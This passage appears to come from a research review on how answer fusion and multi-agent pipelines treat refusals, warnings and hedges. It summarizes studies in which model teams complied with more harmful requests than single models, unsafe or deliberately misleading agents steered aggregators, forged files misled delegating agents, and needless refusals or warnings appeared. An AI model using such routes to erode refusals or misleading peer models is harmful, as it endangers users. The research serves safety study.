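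The judge can refuse too. If OpenRouter's judge returns anything other than an analysis in the required data format, the tool omits the analysis and gives the calling model only the panel's responses. A reply such as "I can't assist with this" would break the format, so the tool would apparently treat the refusal as a technical fault. By default, the same model acts as judge and calling model, and it may well refuse again when it writes the final answer. But if a developer pairs a cautious judge with a more permissive calling model, the judge's refusal could be lost. vLLM's version keeps a judge's unreadable output and marks it as unreadable, so an operator could at least find the refusal in the record.

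### Pressures on the aggregator

Several factors affect what an aggregator does with a written refusal. The evidence for them comes partly from fusion itself and partly from related settings.

A bare refusal is less likely to appear in the merged response because it contains little text for the aggregator to reuse. This is an inference from Khairi and colleagues' measurements of how much text aggregators reuse.

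Candidate answers may also change the task. A model that receives only a harmful request has to decide whether to help. An aggregator also receives several finished answers and an instruction to improve on them, so it may edit them without reconsidering whether the request should be answered at all. None of the papers by Wang, Khairi or Chen and their colleagues measures this effect in fusion, but systems that retrieve documents offer an informative parallel.

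Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, compared models working alone with the same models as agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. They tested five models, four of them small open ones, on two sets of harmful prompts and two sets about social bias. They also tried adding safety instructions that told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before it searched and to check its answer afterwards. The table gives the share of prompts refused on one of the harmful sets.

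| Model | Alone | With Wikipedia search | With search and safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 96% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% | 86% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% | 79% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 85% | 76% |

Search lowered the refusal rate of every model. The safety instructions reversed part of the drop in the four open models, and nearly all of it in Llama. They did not help GPT-4o mini on this set, although the margins of error for its two results with search overlap.

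On one of the bias sets, Wikipedia search reduced Llama's refusals more than modifying the model to suppress them did. Llama refused 80% of the prompts on its own, the version that other developers had modified refused 74%, and the unmodified model with search refused 50%.

In a follow-up with Llama, retrieving one document noticeably lowered refusals, and retrieving ten documents at each of four steps lowered them only slightly more. More accurate searches did not restore the original refusal rates. Safety also declined in Gemma models ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

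Yu and colleagues propose two explanations, neither of which they tested directly. Retrieved text may lead the model to treat the task as summarizing information instead of assessing a request, or the instruction to retrieve and answer may override the model's safety training. Both explanations would also apply to fusion, where the aggregator receives outside text and an instruction to write something from it.

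The parallel has limits in both directions. Unlike web pages, a mixed pool includes at least one refusal, which could prompt the aggregator to reconsider. But a compliant candidate may be a complete harmful answer that needs only light editing, whereas a web page rarely answers the user's exact question. Most of the models in the study were also much smaller than those developers use as aggregators in 2026.

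The same figures are also evidence that an aggregator's own safety training pushes the other way, toward refusal. Even with Wikipedia search, the five models refused about 80% of the harmful prompts in the table on average. An aggregator sees the original request and can refuse it even if every candidate complied. This protects users when the request is harmful, but an overcautious aggregator can also refuse a harmless question that the whole panel answered well. Measurements of models with retrieved documents suggest that safety training still has an effect when other text is present, but the strength of that effect when the text consists of candidate answers has to be inferred.

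Finally, a refusal may influence the aggregator by giving a reason. Candidate A's "I can't advise on combining medicines" provides little information. A refusal that names the risk of serious bleeding adds a fact that the aggregator can check against its knowledge before refusing or adding a warning.

About three quarters of the refusals that Li and colleagues classified included a reason, but the share varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 cited an ethical concern in 92% of its refusals, while Llama 3.1 70B gave no reason in 68% of its own. Reasoning before answering also changed how often some models explained their refusals. Qwen3-32B, for example, left 18% unexplained with reasoning switched off and 9% with it on. A developer's choice of models for a panel therefore affects how much explanation the aggregator receives when they refuse.

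The reason given for a refusal also matters. If the reason is that answering would cause harm, it applies to the request and stays relevant whichever model writes the final answer. A statement such as "my guidelines don't allow this" describes one model's rules, which an aggregator from another company may not share. Such refusals were rare in Li and colleagues' data.

Reasons may have the most effect on requests for specialized advice, which include medical questions. Models declined 47% of harmful prompts of this kind, compared with 95% of those about violent crime. Because the rate is near one half, the models on a panel probably disagree often, so the aggregator has to resolve many of these cases.

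Li and colleagues did not show the refusals to an aggregator, so their data show how often reasons are available but not how often they persuade. An aggregator could also be persuaded by a bad reason. For example, a candidate that refuses the harmless balloon question might cite the danger of explosives.

### Fused answers as training data

Developers also use fusion to produce training data. They fuse answers from several models, called teachers, and train another model, the student, on the results. A refusal that disappears during fusion then affects more than one user, because the student may learn to answer similar requests.

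Khairi and colleagues built such a dataset from 10,000 general prompts, which they translated into nine languages. Five teacher models each generated one answer per prompt, and one of them, Command A, also acted as the aggregator. The researchers made a second dataset for comparison by using a reward model to select the best of the same five answers. They then trained copies of a 111-billion-parameter model on each dataset. On difficult open-ended prompts, a judge preferred the answers of the student trained on fused data to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the other student.

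On a separate set of geography questions, 58.6% of the fused answers were correct, compared with 48.9% for the best single teacher and 40.5% for Command A, the aggregator. Fused data can therefore teach a student to answer questions that the aggregator often gets wrong on its own. The same mechanism could give the student a pattern of refusals that matches none of its teachers and that no developer chose.

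If the aggregator tends to replace refusals with answers, the student is trained on fewer refusals than its teachers produced. If the aggregator follows the instruction to discard unsafe candidates, the student may be trained on more justified refusals than a single permissive teacher would provide. The aggregator might also keep the reasons for refusing but remove the stock phrases. In Kim and Kim's fine-tuning experiment, training on reasons alone reduced needless refusals but slightly raised compliance with harmful requests on one of two test sets. Fused data might have a similar effect, although Kim and Kim's training examples came from a different process.

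Khairi and colleagues tested their student models on open-ended prompts, translation, mathematics and geography, but did not measure refusals or safety. They warn that they cannot fully protect a student from a malicious teacher, and that fusion probably offers less protection than selection. They released the fused and selected datasets where licences allowed, so other researchers can count the refusals in each and compare models trained on them.

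## Do combined systems answer harmful requests that a single model would refuse?

In the test closest to fusion, a team of four copies of one safety-trained model complied with 87% of the harmful requests in a public test set, while the same model alone complied with 59%. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Train Locally, Learn Together* to motivate a method for training teams of models. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the four copies differed only in their instructions.

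They built two kinds of team. In the hierarchical team, three analyzers work on the request independently, and a synthesizer compares their analyses and writes the final answer. This is the same method as fusion. In the sequential team, a solver drafts an answer, a verifier looks for errors, a corrector repairs them, and a decider issues the final version.

| Test set | What the judge counts | Single model | Sequential team | Hierarchical team |
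|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | Compliance with a harmful request | 59.1% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| JailbreakBench | Compliance with a harmful request | 44.0% | 79.0% | 89.0% |
| OR-Bench, toxic prompts | Compliance with a harmful request | 21.4% | 24.2% | 27.2% |
| HarmBench | Harmful content in the answer | 17.0% | 17.6% | 19.5% |
| XSTest, safe prompts | Refusal of a harmless request | 12.8% | 6.8% | 5.6% |

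The HarmBench results are very different from those in the first two rows. On its 159 prompts, the single model gave 27 harmful answers, the sequential team 28 and the hierarchical team 31. Each system was run only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The judges' different criteria may be part of the explanation. A reply that accepts a harmful request but offers only generalities fails under the StrongReject judge, which scores whether the system complied. The same reply could pass under the HarmBench judge, which scores whether the answer is harmful. If so, the teams stopped refusing many requests but produced little additional harmful text.

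Differences between the judges do not fully explain the results, though, because OR-Bench also counts compliance, and the teams' rates rose by only 3 and 6 points there. The prompts also differ between test sets, and Chen and colleagues warn against comparing absolute rates across them. Scoring the same answers for both compliance and harm would separate the effect of the judges from that of the prompts.

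The teams also refused about half as many harmless requests as the single model did and solved more mathematics problems, so a developer who looked only at helpfulness would see an improvement.

### Role prompts or merging?

These results do not show that merging caused the loss of refusals, because the teams also had role prompts suited to exam questions. The solver is instructed to solve the question completely and commit to a specific answer rather than hedge. One analyzer is instructed to proceed by elimination, and another to test candidate answers on concrete values. A model with such instructions might refuse less often even when working alone.

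Chen and colleagues do not report results for two useful controls, a single model with the solver's prompt and a synthesizer that merges ordinary answers from models without special roles. The sequential team offers a partial check because it has no independent candidates to merge. Its compliance on StrongReject still rose by 23 points, compared with 27 for the hierarchical team. Much of the increase probably comes from something both teams share, such as the role prompts or building on another agent's text.

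If the three analyzers had each complied as often as the single model, independently of one another, a majority vote among them would have complied with about 64% of the StrongReject prompts. A rule that answers whenever any analyzer answers would have complied with 93%. The team actually complied with 87%, so the synthesizer might have acted more like this second rule than like a majority vote.

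The synthesizer may have used the response from whichever analyzer answered, or the role prompts may have kept most analyzers from refusing. The analyzers' own refusal rates would show which happened, but the published rates cover only the final answers.

### An unsafe analyzer or an unsafe synthesizer

Chen and colleagues next replaced some of the agents with a modified copy of Qwen3-8B that seldom refuses. They used HarmBench to measure the effect. On its own, the modified copy gave harmful answers to 73.0% of the prompts.

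| Modified agent in the hierarchical team | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| One of the three analyzers | 22.6% to 27.0%, depending on which |
| The synthesizer | 52.8% |
| All four | 73.0% |

The unmodified team gave 31 harmful answers. With one unsafe analyzer, it gave between 36 and 43, so the safety-trained synthesizer kept most of the unsafe analyzer's harmful content out of the final answers. With an unsafe synthesizer, the team gave 84. That was still fewer than the same unsafe model gave alone, so the three safety-trained analyses apparently prevented a harmful answer on about a fifth of the prompts.

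When the synthesizer was unsafe, adding more safety-trained analyzers did not further reduce harmful answers. A team of three gave harmful answers to 45.3% of prompts and a team of eight to 51.6%, with no clear trend for the sizes in between.

In the sequential team, the first writer had more influence than the last. An unsafe solver, which writes the first draft, raised the rate from 17.6% for the unmodified team to 42.8%, while an unsafe decider, which issues the final answer, raised it only to 18.9%. One possible reason is that the decider receives a nearly finished answer and mostly keeps it, while the synthesizer has to compose its own. If so, a refusal is fairly likely to survive when it is the only draft, even if the next model would seldom refuse by itself.

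Judging by these figures, the choice of aggregator matters more in a fusion system than the choice of any single candidate model. However, the figures come from single runs with one small model family.

To reduce harmful answers, Chen and colleagues trained all the agents together, rewarding each for its own message and for the safety of the team's final answer. In the hierarchical team with an unsafe synthesizer, this cut the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 52.8% to 26.4%, while training each agent separately cut it only to 34.6%. Joint training also raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 8.4% to 13.6%.

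Safety training did less for the hierarchical team that had no unsafe member, whose compliance with harmful requests on StrongReject fell from 86.6% to 78.9%, still well above the single model's 59.1%. The sequential team's compliance fell much more, from 81.8% to 50.2%. Safety training for a team may therefore work poorly on the hierarchical layout, which most resembles fusion.

### Debate usually makes answers safer

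Other ways of combining models have reduced harmful answers. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) had three models answer a harmful prompt, read one another's answers and revise their own, for three rounds. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, labelled every answer safe or unsafe, and agreed with human labels on 87% of a sample of 315.

The first trio was Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini. The second was Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on HarmBench.

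| Method | First trio | Second trio |
|---|---|---|
| One answer each, no interaction | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Each model revises its own answer | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Debate among the three | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Debate with a fourth model asking probing questions | 21.0% | 28.9% |

The debate figures average all three rounds, including the first, when no model has yet read another's answer. The round-by-round results for three much larger models show the decline more clearly. Between the first and third rounds, unsafe answers fell from 5.5% to 0.5% for Grok-4, from 28.3% to 2.5% for the full DeepSeek-R1 and from 9.0% to 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

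The gain seems to come from revision. A debater returns to its own answer and can withdraw it, while an aggregator usually writes once. Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. When Asad and colleagues drew five independent answers from each model in the second trio, 42.7% of the answers were unsafe, barely less than with one answer each.

This study has no aggregator, so it does not show what would happen if the debaters' answers were fused. It suggests that a round of debate before fusion would leave fewer harmful candidates to merge. That is a reason to test such a design, although it would require more model calls and take longer.

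Debate also turned some safe answers into unsafe ones. Llama and Phi often began with short, cautious replies, then gave unsafe detail as they responded to the other models. Llama's share of unsafe answers was 21.9% alone, 21.3% in plain debate, and 19.1% when it revised its own answers without partners. In a layered system such as mixture-of-agents, a model that refuses in the first layer could likewise answer in the second.

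### Peer votes can lose the safest member's judgment

Pecerskis and Smirnovs (2026), in *Mixture-of-Models*, replaced the aggregator with a vote. Three models each propose an answer, score the other two proposals without seeing which model wrote them, and then revise. The system returns one of the proposals unchanged, so it is a form of selection. They tested it on DarkBench, which scores manipulative and harmful behaviour in six categories, where lower scores are better.

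| Category | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Combined, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful generation | 0.118 | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.091 | 0.156 |
| Sycophancy | 0.245 | 0.073 | 0.064 | 0.111 | 0.040 | 0.143 |
| Overall | 0.376 | 0.329 | 0.314 | 0.318 | 0.285 | 0.307 |

The combined system scored better overall than every member in rounds 2 and 3, but its harmful generation score was five to nine times as high as that of GPT-OSS-20B, its safest member. In two of the three rounds, it was about as bad on harmful generation as its worst member. Scores vary between rounds, so small differences mean little, but the gap with GPT-OSS-20B appears in all three.

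The likely cause, which Pecerskis and Smirnovs acknowledge, is that smaller models that miss a harmful pattern can outvote the one that recognizes it. Like a majority vote, peer scoring is therefore weak on requests that most voters misjudge. Pecerskis and Smirnovs propose giving models different voting weights or adding specialized safety models.

### A planner's refusals can cancel an increase in harm

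A combined system can match a single model's average but behave quite differently on individual requests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a pipeline in which a planner turns a request into steps and an executor carries them out (*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*). They used 30 harmful scenarios, each worded once explicitly and once to resemble routine work. In the main configuration, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the planner and GPT-4o-mini was the executor.

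GPT-4o-mini complied 43.3% of the time when given the explicit requests directly, and 64.4% of the time with the routine wording. When the same reworded requests went through the planner, compliance returned to 43.3%, so comparing only the first and last figures would miss both the increase and the decrease.

Liu and colleagues also divided the runs by whether the planner refused or produced steps. The executor complied in 6.3% of runs where the planner refused and 78.6% of runs where the planner produced steps. The protection came from the planner's refusals, and there was little sign that its plans made requests safer.

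A planner refuses the most blatant requests and lets through those that look acceptable, which an executor would also accept more readily, so the 78.6% does not prove that planning makes a request more dangerous. The 6.3% is relevant to merging, but it comes from an easy case because the executor received only the planner's refusal, whereas an aggregator with a mixed pool also receives finished answers.

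The cancellation did not occur with every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 8.9% of the explicit requests when it received them directly, but with 38.9% of the reworded requests in the full pipeline with the same planner. When Gemini was also the planner, it complied with 75.6% of the reworded requests. A model's refusal rate when tested alone can therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

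The executor's standard prompt states that the planner has validated and approved the task. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues replaced this sentence with an instruction to evaluate the task independently, and compliance fell from 60.0% to 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 60.0% to 23.3% for a DeepSeek model. An aggregator's prompt could include a similar instruction to judge the user's request before using any candidate, though no one has measured its effect in fusion.

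The exact rates in this study are uncertain. Its main judge gave compliance rates 13 to 28 percentage points higher than the strictest of three judges, depending on the executor. With only 30 scenarios, none of the separate effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The effect of the routine wording became clear for three of the four executors in a larger set of 114 scenarios, but the net effect of the whole pipeline varied with the scenarios and the models.

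### When safe and unsafe advice compete

In these experiments, the number of safe and unsafe messages varied from prompt to prompt. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) controlled the team's composition more closely in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, using a benchmark called TrustFork. Before acting on a computer system, the model in charge (the orchestrator) can consult four subagents, one with a risky goal and three that remain aligned with the user. The benchmark has 1,890 tasks, and its 27,826 valid runs cover 16 combinations of orchestrator and agent software.

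The risky subagent still influenced outcomes when outnumbered three to one. In tasks where the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available 84.0% of the time but decided the outcome 25.0% of the time.

Among tasks with at least one unsafe response, orchestrators adopted unsafe advice in 63.8% when they could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 33.5% when they had to consult all four. Consulting more subagents therefore helped, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread further through the system fell by only about five percentage points.

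One reason is that safe responses often include no objection to the unsafe ones. When orchestrators consulted all four subagents, they received evidence against any of the responses in only about half of the tasks. The extra responses supported the risky advice more often than they contradicted it. Merging candidate responses may have the same weakness, since a candidate can be a refusal or a harmless alternative with no explanation of what is wrong with the other answers.

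When orchestrators received an explicit contradiction of the risky response, they still acted on that response in 72.0% of cases on average across the 16 systems, with a range from 48.0% to 100%. This failure is serious but uncommon, because most runs contained no contradiction to ignore. Mao and colleagues counted it in 760 of the valid runs.

Risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction changed the orchestrator's decision before its first action, compared with 56.5% when the change came afterwards. An aggregator that merges text has the better timing, because it reads every candidate before it writes. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks when the objection came from a subagent in its own model family, compared with 3.3% when it came from a subagent in another family.

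The software between the models also affected the outcome. When it launched every requested subagent, a safer response reached the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks under one program and 20.0% under another. Hiding the subagents' model names and other identity labels helped most consistently of the three defences Mao and colleagues tried. Requiring a check before action helped when enough of the subagents' responses came back, but mostly failed otherwise.

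### One misleading candidate

TrustFork concerns actions, but a study of text alone also found that one bad model can have a large effect. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested mixture-of-agents systems with three models in the first layer, three in the second and one final aggregator, and instructed some of the models to mislead the others.

On a set of open-ended questions, the intact system had a win rate of 49.2% against a reference model. When one of its seven models was misleading, the rate fell to 37.9%, which erased the benefit of using several models.

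The drop was larger in a reading test where the aggregator had to answer multiple-choice questions without access to the passage. In the worst case, each of the other models received only part of the passage, and one misleading model in the second layer reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. With no help, the aggregator scored 37.9%. The aggregator was unusually dependent on the candidate responses in this test, whereas one that receives a harmful request can assess it directly.

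Wolf and colleagues found that aggregators with 70 or 405 billion parameters resisted the misleading models better than one with 8 billion, though the two larger ones differed little. Truthful answers also had some influence on the misleading models. Three of them did less damage in the second layer, after reading honest answers from the first, than in the first layer.

These models argued for wrong answers, which is different from refusing. The results show how much a single persuasive candidate can influence an aggregator.

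Wolf and colleagues also developed defences that need no labelled examples of deception, and report that these recovered most of the lost performance. A developer who borrows such a defence should check whether it suppresses refusals, because any method that discounts the candidate that disagrees with the rest would discount a lone refusal as readily as a lone falsehood.

### A strong aggregator with weak sources

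A capable aggregator does not fully protect a system whose other models miss a problem. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in which a strong model can pass work to a cheaper one. The agents had to answer 180 factual questions from a store of files that contained forged information alongside the genuine record. The table shows how many answers followed the forgery in one version of the test.

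| Who read the files | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The strong model | 1 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| An equally strong model, reporting to the strong one | 0 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| A weaker model, reporting to the strong one | 20 of 180 | 44 of 180 |
| The weaker model alone | 22 of 180 | 58 of 180 |

Delegating to an equally strong model caused almost no errors, so the handover alone does not explain the failures. When a weaker model read the files, the whole system's error rate was close to that model's own. This pattern holds only when the strong model can detect the forgery. Another version of the forgery fooled Codex's strong model in 172 of 180 cases even when it read the files itself.

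The weaker model's reports often omitted the warning signs. In a harder version of the test, Claude Code's strong model detected the forgery's missing provenance in all 180 runs when it read the files directly, but the weaker model's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180. The strong model gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 cases, and in 54 of the 84 where the report omitted the problem.

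The link is only a correlation, and it did not appear in the easier version. The 21 errors also show that the strong model does not always act on a warning passed to it. In simulations by Wang and Mannby, five aggregators that were almost never unsafe on their own repeated a corrupted subagent's error in 751 of 757 trials.

The same false report led the strong model to a wrong answer in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a subagent's result, and in 18 of 39 when it arrived as a message from a peer. An aggregator might similarly give more weight to candidates that its prompt presents as completed work than to those it presents as opinions.

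These are factual errors, and none involves a refusal. They matter most for fusion systems in which the aggregator reads a summary of the candidates instead of the originals. If the summarizing model overlooks the reason for a refusal, even a stronger aggregator may be unable to take that reason into account.

### A fixed number of refusals

A direct experiment would give an aggregator the same harmful request several times, with one, two, three or four refusals among five candidates, and count how often the merged answer is a refusal. None of these seven studies does this. Some fix which models take part and others fix which member is unsafe, but the number of refusals still varies. These designs can show whether a cautious member changes the results on average, but not how many candidates must refuse before the aggregator does.

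The nearest substitute is a debate in which one model refuses almost every time. Asad and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, which gave unsafe answers to only 1.3% of HarmBench prompts, debate Grok-3-mini and the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS mostly repeated a brief refusal and did not engage with the others.

The other two models still became somewhat safer. Unsafe answers fell from 45% to 30.2% for Grok and from 44.8% to 37.0% for R1. R1 gave fewer unsafe answers than when it revised its answers alone (43.2%) or debated with Gemma and Qwen (40.1%). The steady refusals may have contributed, but R1 also had a different second partner, so the comparison cannot isolate their effect.

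In one of these debates, the prompt was a request for a persuasive social media post falsely accusing a named person. GPT-OSS refused, while Grok and R1 both wrote the post. In the second round, after all three had seen the refusal, Grok rewrote its answer to stress uncertainty and the need for verification. R1 continued to produce harmful text. Grok also suggested that GPT-OSS improve its refusal by explaining why the topic was restricted.

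## Do warnings and expressions of uncertainty survive in the merged answer?

Most requests should be answered rather than refused, and any caution in the candidate responses appears as qualifications, such as a warning about a drug, a limit on who should follow the advice, or an "I'm not sure". A merged answer can give correct information and still omit these qualifications.

When only one candidate includes a qualification, its absence from the others is better evidence against a hedge than against a safety caveat. Suppose one candidate includes the claim that ibuprofen "may" raise the risk of bleeding with a blood thinner, and four others include the same claim without the "may". The agreement among the four is evidence that ibuprofen does raise the risk, so an aggregator can reasonably drop the "may". But if one candidate includes a warning about bleeding and the other four cover only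 ibuprofen's relief of back pain, those four are not evidence against the warning, because they don't cover risks at all.

### How the rule changes the outcome

Suppose each of five candidates independently includes a needed caveat with probability 0.4. If the merged answer keeps only what a majority of candidates include, the caveat survives when three, four or five of them have it:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.32

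Suppose each of five candidates independently has a 40% chance of including a caveat. If the merged answer keeps only what most candidates include, the caveat survives 32% of the time, less often than in a single response. If the merged answer keeps whatever any candidate includes, the caveat survives with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

The second rule also collects needless warnings. If the ibuprofen user is a 70-year-old man, one candidate might add that ibuprofen is unsafe in late pregnancy, which is irrelevant to him. Another might tell him to avoid paracetamol too, which contradicts NHS advice and would steer him away from the painkiller he can take. In the last column of the table, each such warning is assumed to appear in 10% of candidates.

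| Rule | Needed caveat survives | Each needless warning survives |
|---|---|---|
| Single response, no merging | 40% | 10% |
| Keep if any of five includes it | 92% | 41% |
| Keep if at least two include it | 66% | 8% |
| Keep if a majority include it | 32% | 0.9% |

If there were ten possible needless warnings, a single response would contain one on average, and an answer merged under the "any" rule would contain about four. The man would have to find the bleeding risk among them. Requiring a warning to appear in two candidates keeps the needed caveat more often than a single response does and lets through fewer needless ones, but only because the needed caveat is more common in this example. Counting can't distinguish a rare, vital warning from a rare, useless one, so a rule for minority caveats has to depend on what the warning is about.

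As with refusals, correlation between candidates would bring all these rates closer to those of a single response.

Some caveats appear in far fewer than 40% of responses. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that medical disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of language models' responses to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% by 2025. At the later rate, a set of five independent candidates would contain a disclaimer only about 5% of the time, so even a merging rule that kept a disclaimer found in any candidate would usually have none to keep. But a disclaimer can be as general as a reminder that the model is not a licensed provider, and specific warnings about a drug may be more common.

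### What a hedge is worth

Hedging in an answer is informative about its accuracy. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) took claims that a Qwen model and a Llama model made from their own knowledge and grouped them by wording.

| Wording of the claim | Qwen: claims correct | Llama: claims correct |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
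| No hedge word | 58.7% | 61.1% |

An aggregator that deletes "not sure" from one of Qwen's claims therefore makes a claim that is probably wrong look probably right. But Qwen used none of these words in 67% of its answers, so much of its uncertainty would never reach an aggregator.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe the loss of uncertainty as a general weakness of systems built from several components. One component makes a shaky decision and passes on only the result, which the next component treats as settled. When they also passed on a signal of the first component's uncertainty, overconfidence fell in every model they tested. They discuss agents that exchange search queries, tool calls and intermediate answers, but a layered mixture-of-agents has similar handoffs. If each rewrite preserved a hedge 80% of the time, two rewrites would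 preserve it 64% of the time.

To preserve uncertainty, an aggregator has to choose words that match it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how well nine models do this, from small open ones to GPT-5.4. Each model received samples from a simulated prediction, such as the chance of a flood, and chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input again, but their choices often contradicted the order of the underlying numbers, especially for uncertainty. Supplying the exact statistics did not solve the problem.

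Unlike these models, which started from numbers, an aggregator starts from other models' words. It could still easily change the strength of a claim if it replaces "may", "probably" and "does" with a single phrase. Running it again might not reveal the error, because it could produce the same wrong phrase each time.

### Evidence from summarization

Summarization offers the closest large body of evidence on qualifications. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarized. They checked whether each text contained a conclusion of one of three broad kinds:

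- a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no number or quantifier
- a finding in the present tense, when the study reported what happened in one sample
- a recommendation to act

The table shows how many texts contained such a conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and some of the newer models' summaries of them. The "accuracy" prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

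| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models that received both prompts, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, but did not test this. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The published aggregator prompts rely on requests for accuracy, so developers should still test whether such requests preserve qualifications.

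The models were also worse than human experts at avoiding broad conclusions. On 100 medical articles, the odds that a model's summary contained one were nearly five times the odds for a summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which specialists write for other doctors.

In one example, a trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, compared with placebo. In Llama 3.3 70B's version, the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This version omitted the dose and duration and added a claim of safety that was not in the original conclusion.

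The broad conclusions often still contained words such as "may" or "suggests", so a summary can keep its hedges but lose the limits on who should follow the advice and when. Those limits are closer to safety caveats than the hedges are, although changing the past tense to the present is much less serious than omitting a drug warning.

A second study, *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026), counted hedges before and after a small Qwen model summarized the transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos. Conversational hedges, the Japanese equivalents of "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder", fell from about 46 to 9 per 1,000 words. Formal hedges, such as "probably" and "in some cases", rose slightly to about 5 per 1,000. Words that express certainty also became rarer, so the summaries were not simply more assertive.

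Candidates in a merging system are already fairly formal, so they contain more of the kinds of hedges that survived here. Many of the lost hedges may also have been habits of speech that expressed little doubt.

When a model extracted the medical sentences word for word instead of rewriting them, the rate of hedges did not change significantly. But in the eight videos that Wake and colleagues checked by hand, the model extracted only 23% of the medical sentences. A merging system that copies passages from its candidates could likewise preserve the wording of each warning it copies but miss most warnings.

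The compression also affected how a second model judged whether each video was misleading. Of the 74 videos, 64 were misleading. The model mistook 1 of these for a sound video when it read the full transcripts, 9 when it read the extracted sentences and 32 when it read the summaries. Wake and colleagues could not establish which lost cues caused the errors.

Merging candidates differs from summarizing one text in ways that could help or hurt a caveat. Unlike a summary, a merged answer doesn't have to be shorter than its sources, which leaves room for caveats. Several candidates may repeat a warning, making it more noticeable, and an aggregator that can answer the question itself can add a warning that every candidate missed. But a caveat that appears in only one candidate competes with complete answers that omit it, which rarely happens within a single source text. An aggregator instructed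 to discard weak parts, like the one in Khairi and colleagues' system, may wrongly treat the caveat as one.

### Evidence from synthesis

*Compute as Teacher* tested fusion on 500 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores responses against criteria written by physicians. Each of three small models wrote eight responses to every conversation and then fused its own eight into one.

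| Model | Single response | Best of eight, chosen by the model | Fused answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

In another set of results in the same paper, the gain over a single response is 3 to 4 points instead of 5 to 6. Either way, the fused answers met more of the physicians' criteria overall. The study reports only total scores, not separate scores for criteria about warnings or uncertainty. A fused answer could gain more points for added facts than it loses for a missing warning, so its total would still rise. Scoring the criteria about warnings and uncertainty separately would show whether fused answers keep these caveats, and it would not require new responses.

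The prompt for these medical conversations contains instructions that could conflict over caveats. The aggregator must "preserve all key insights", but also look for common themes and avoid making the result much longer than the originals. A different prompt, for mathematics, adds "Avoid discarding unique or contradictory insights". The medical prompt lacks this instruction, which could protect a warning found in only one candidate.

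The aggregator also doesn't receive the user's question. The researchers left it out because including it made little difference in a preliminary test on mathematics, but it may matter more for medical questions. Candidate C in the ibuprofen example never mentions a blood thinner, so if every candidate resembled it, the aggregator's input would not show that a warning was necessary.

*Compute as Teacher* uses fused answers mainly for training, where a lost caveat could have a lasting effect. The model turns each fused answer into a checklist and is rewarded for new responses that satisfy it. If fusion drops a warning, the checklist will probably omit it too, and the model will get no reward for including the warning in a new response.

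A second system applies an explicit threshold. Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, introduced ConGrs, short for consensus graphs, which merges five responses from one model in four steps:

1. A program aligns the texts and finds the passages that all five share.
2. A second model groups the differing passages between them by meaning.
3. The system keeps each passage that enough responses support, either two of five or three of five in the main tests.
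4. The second model tidies the result into readable text.

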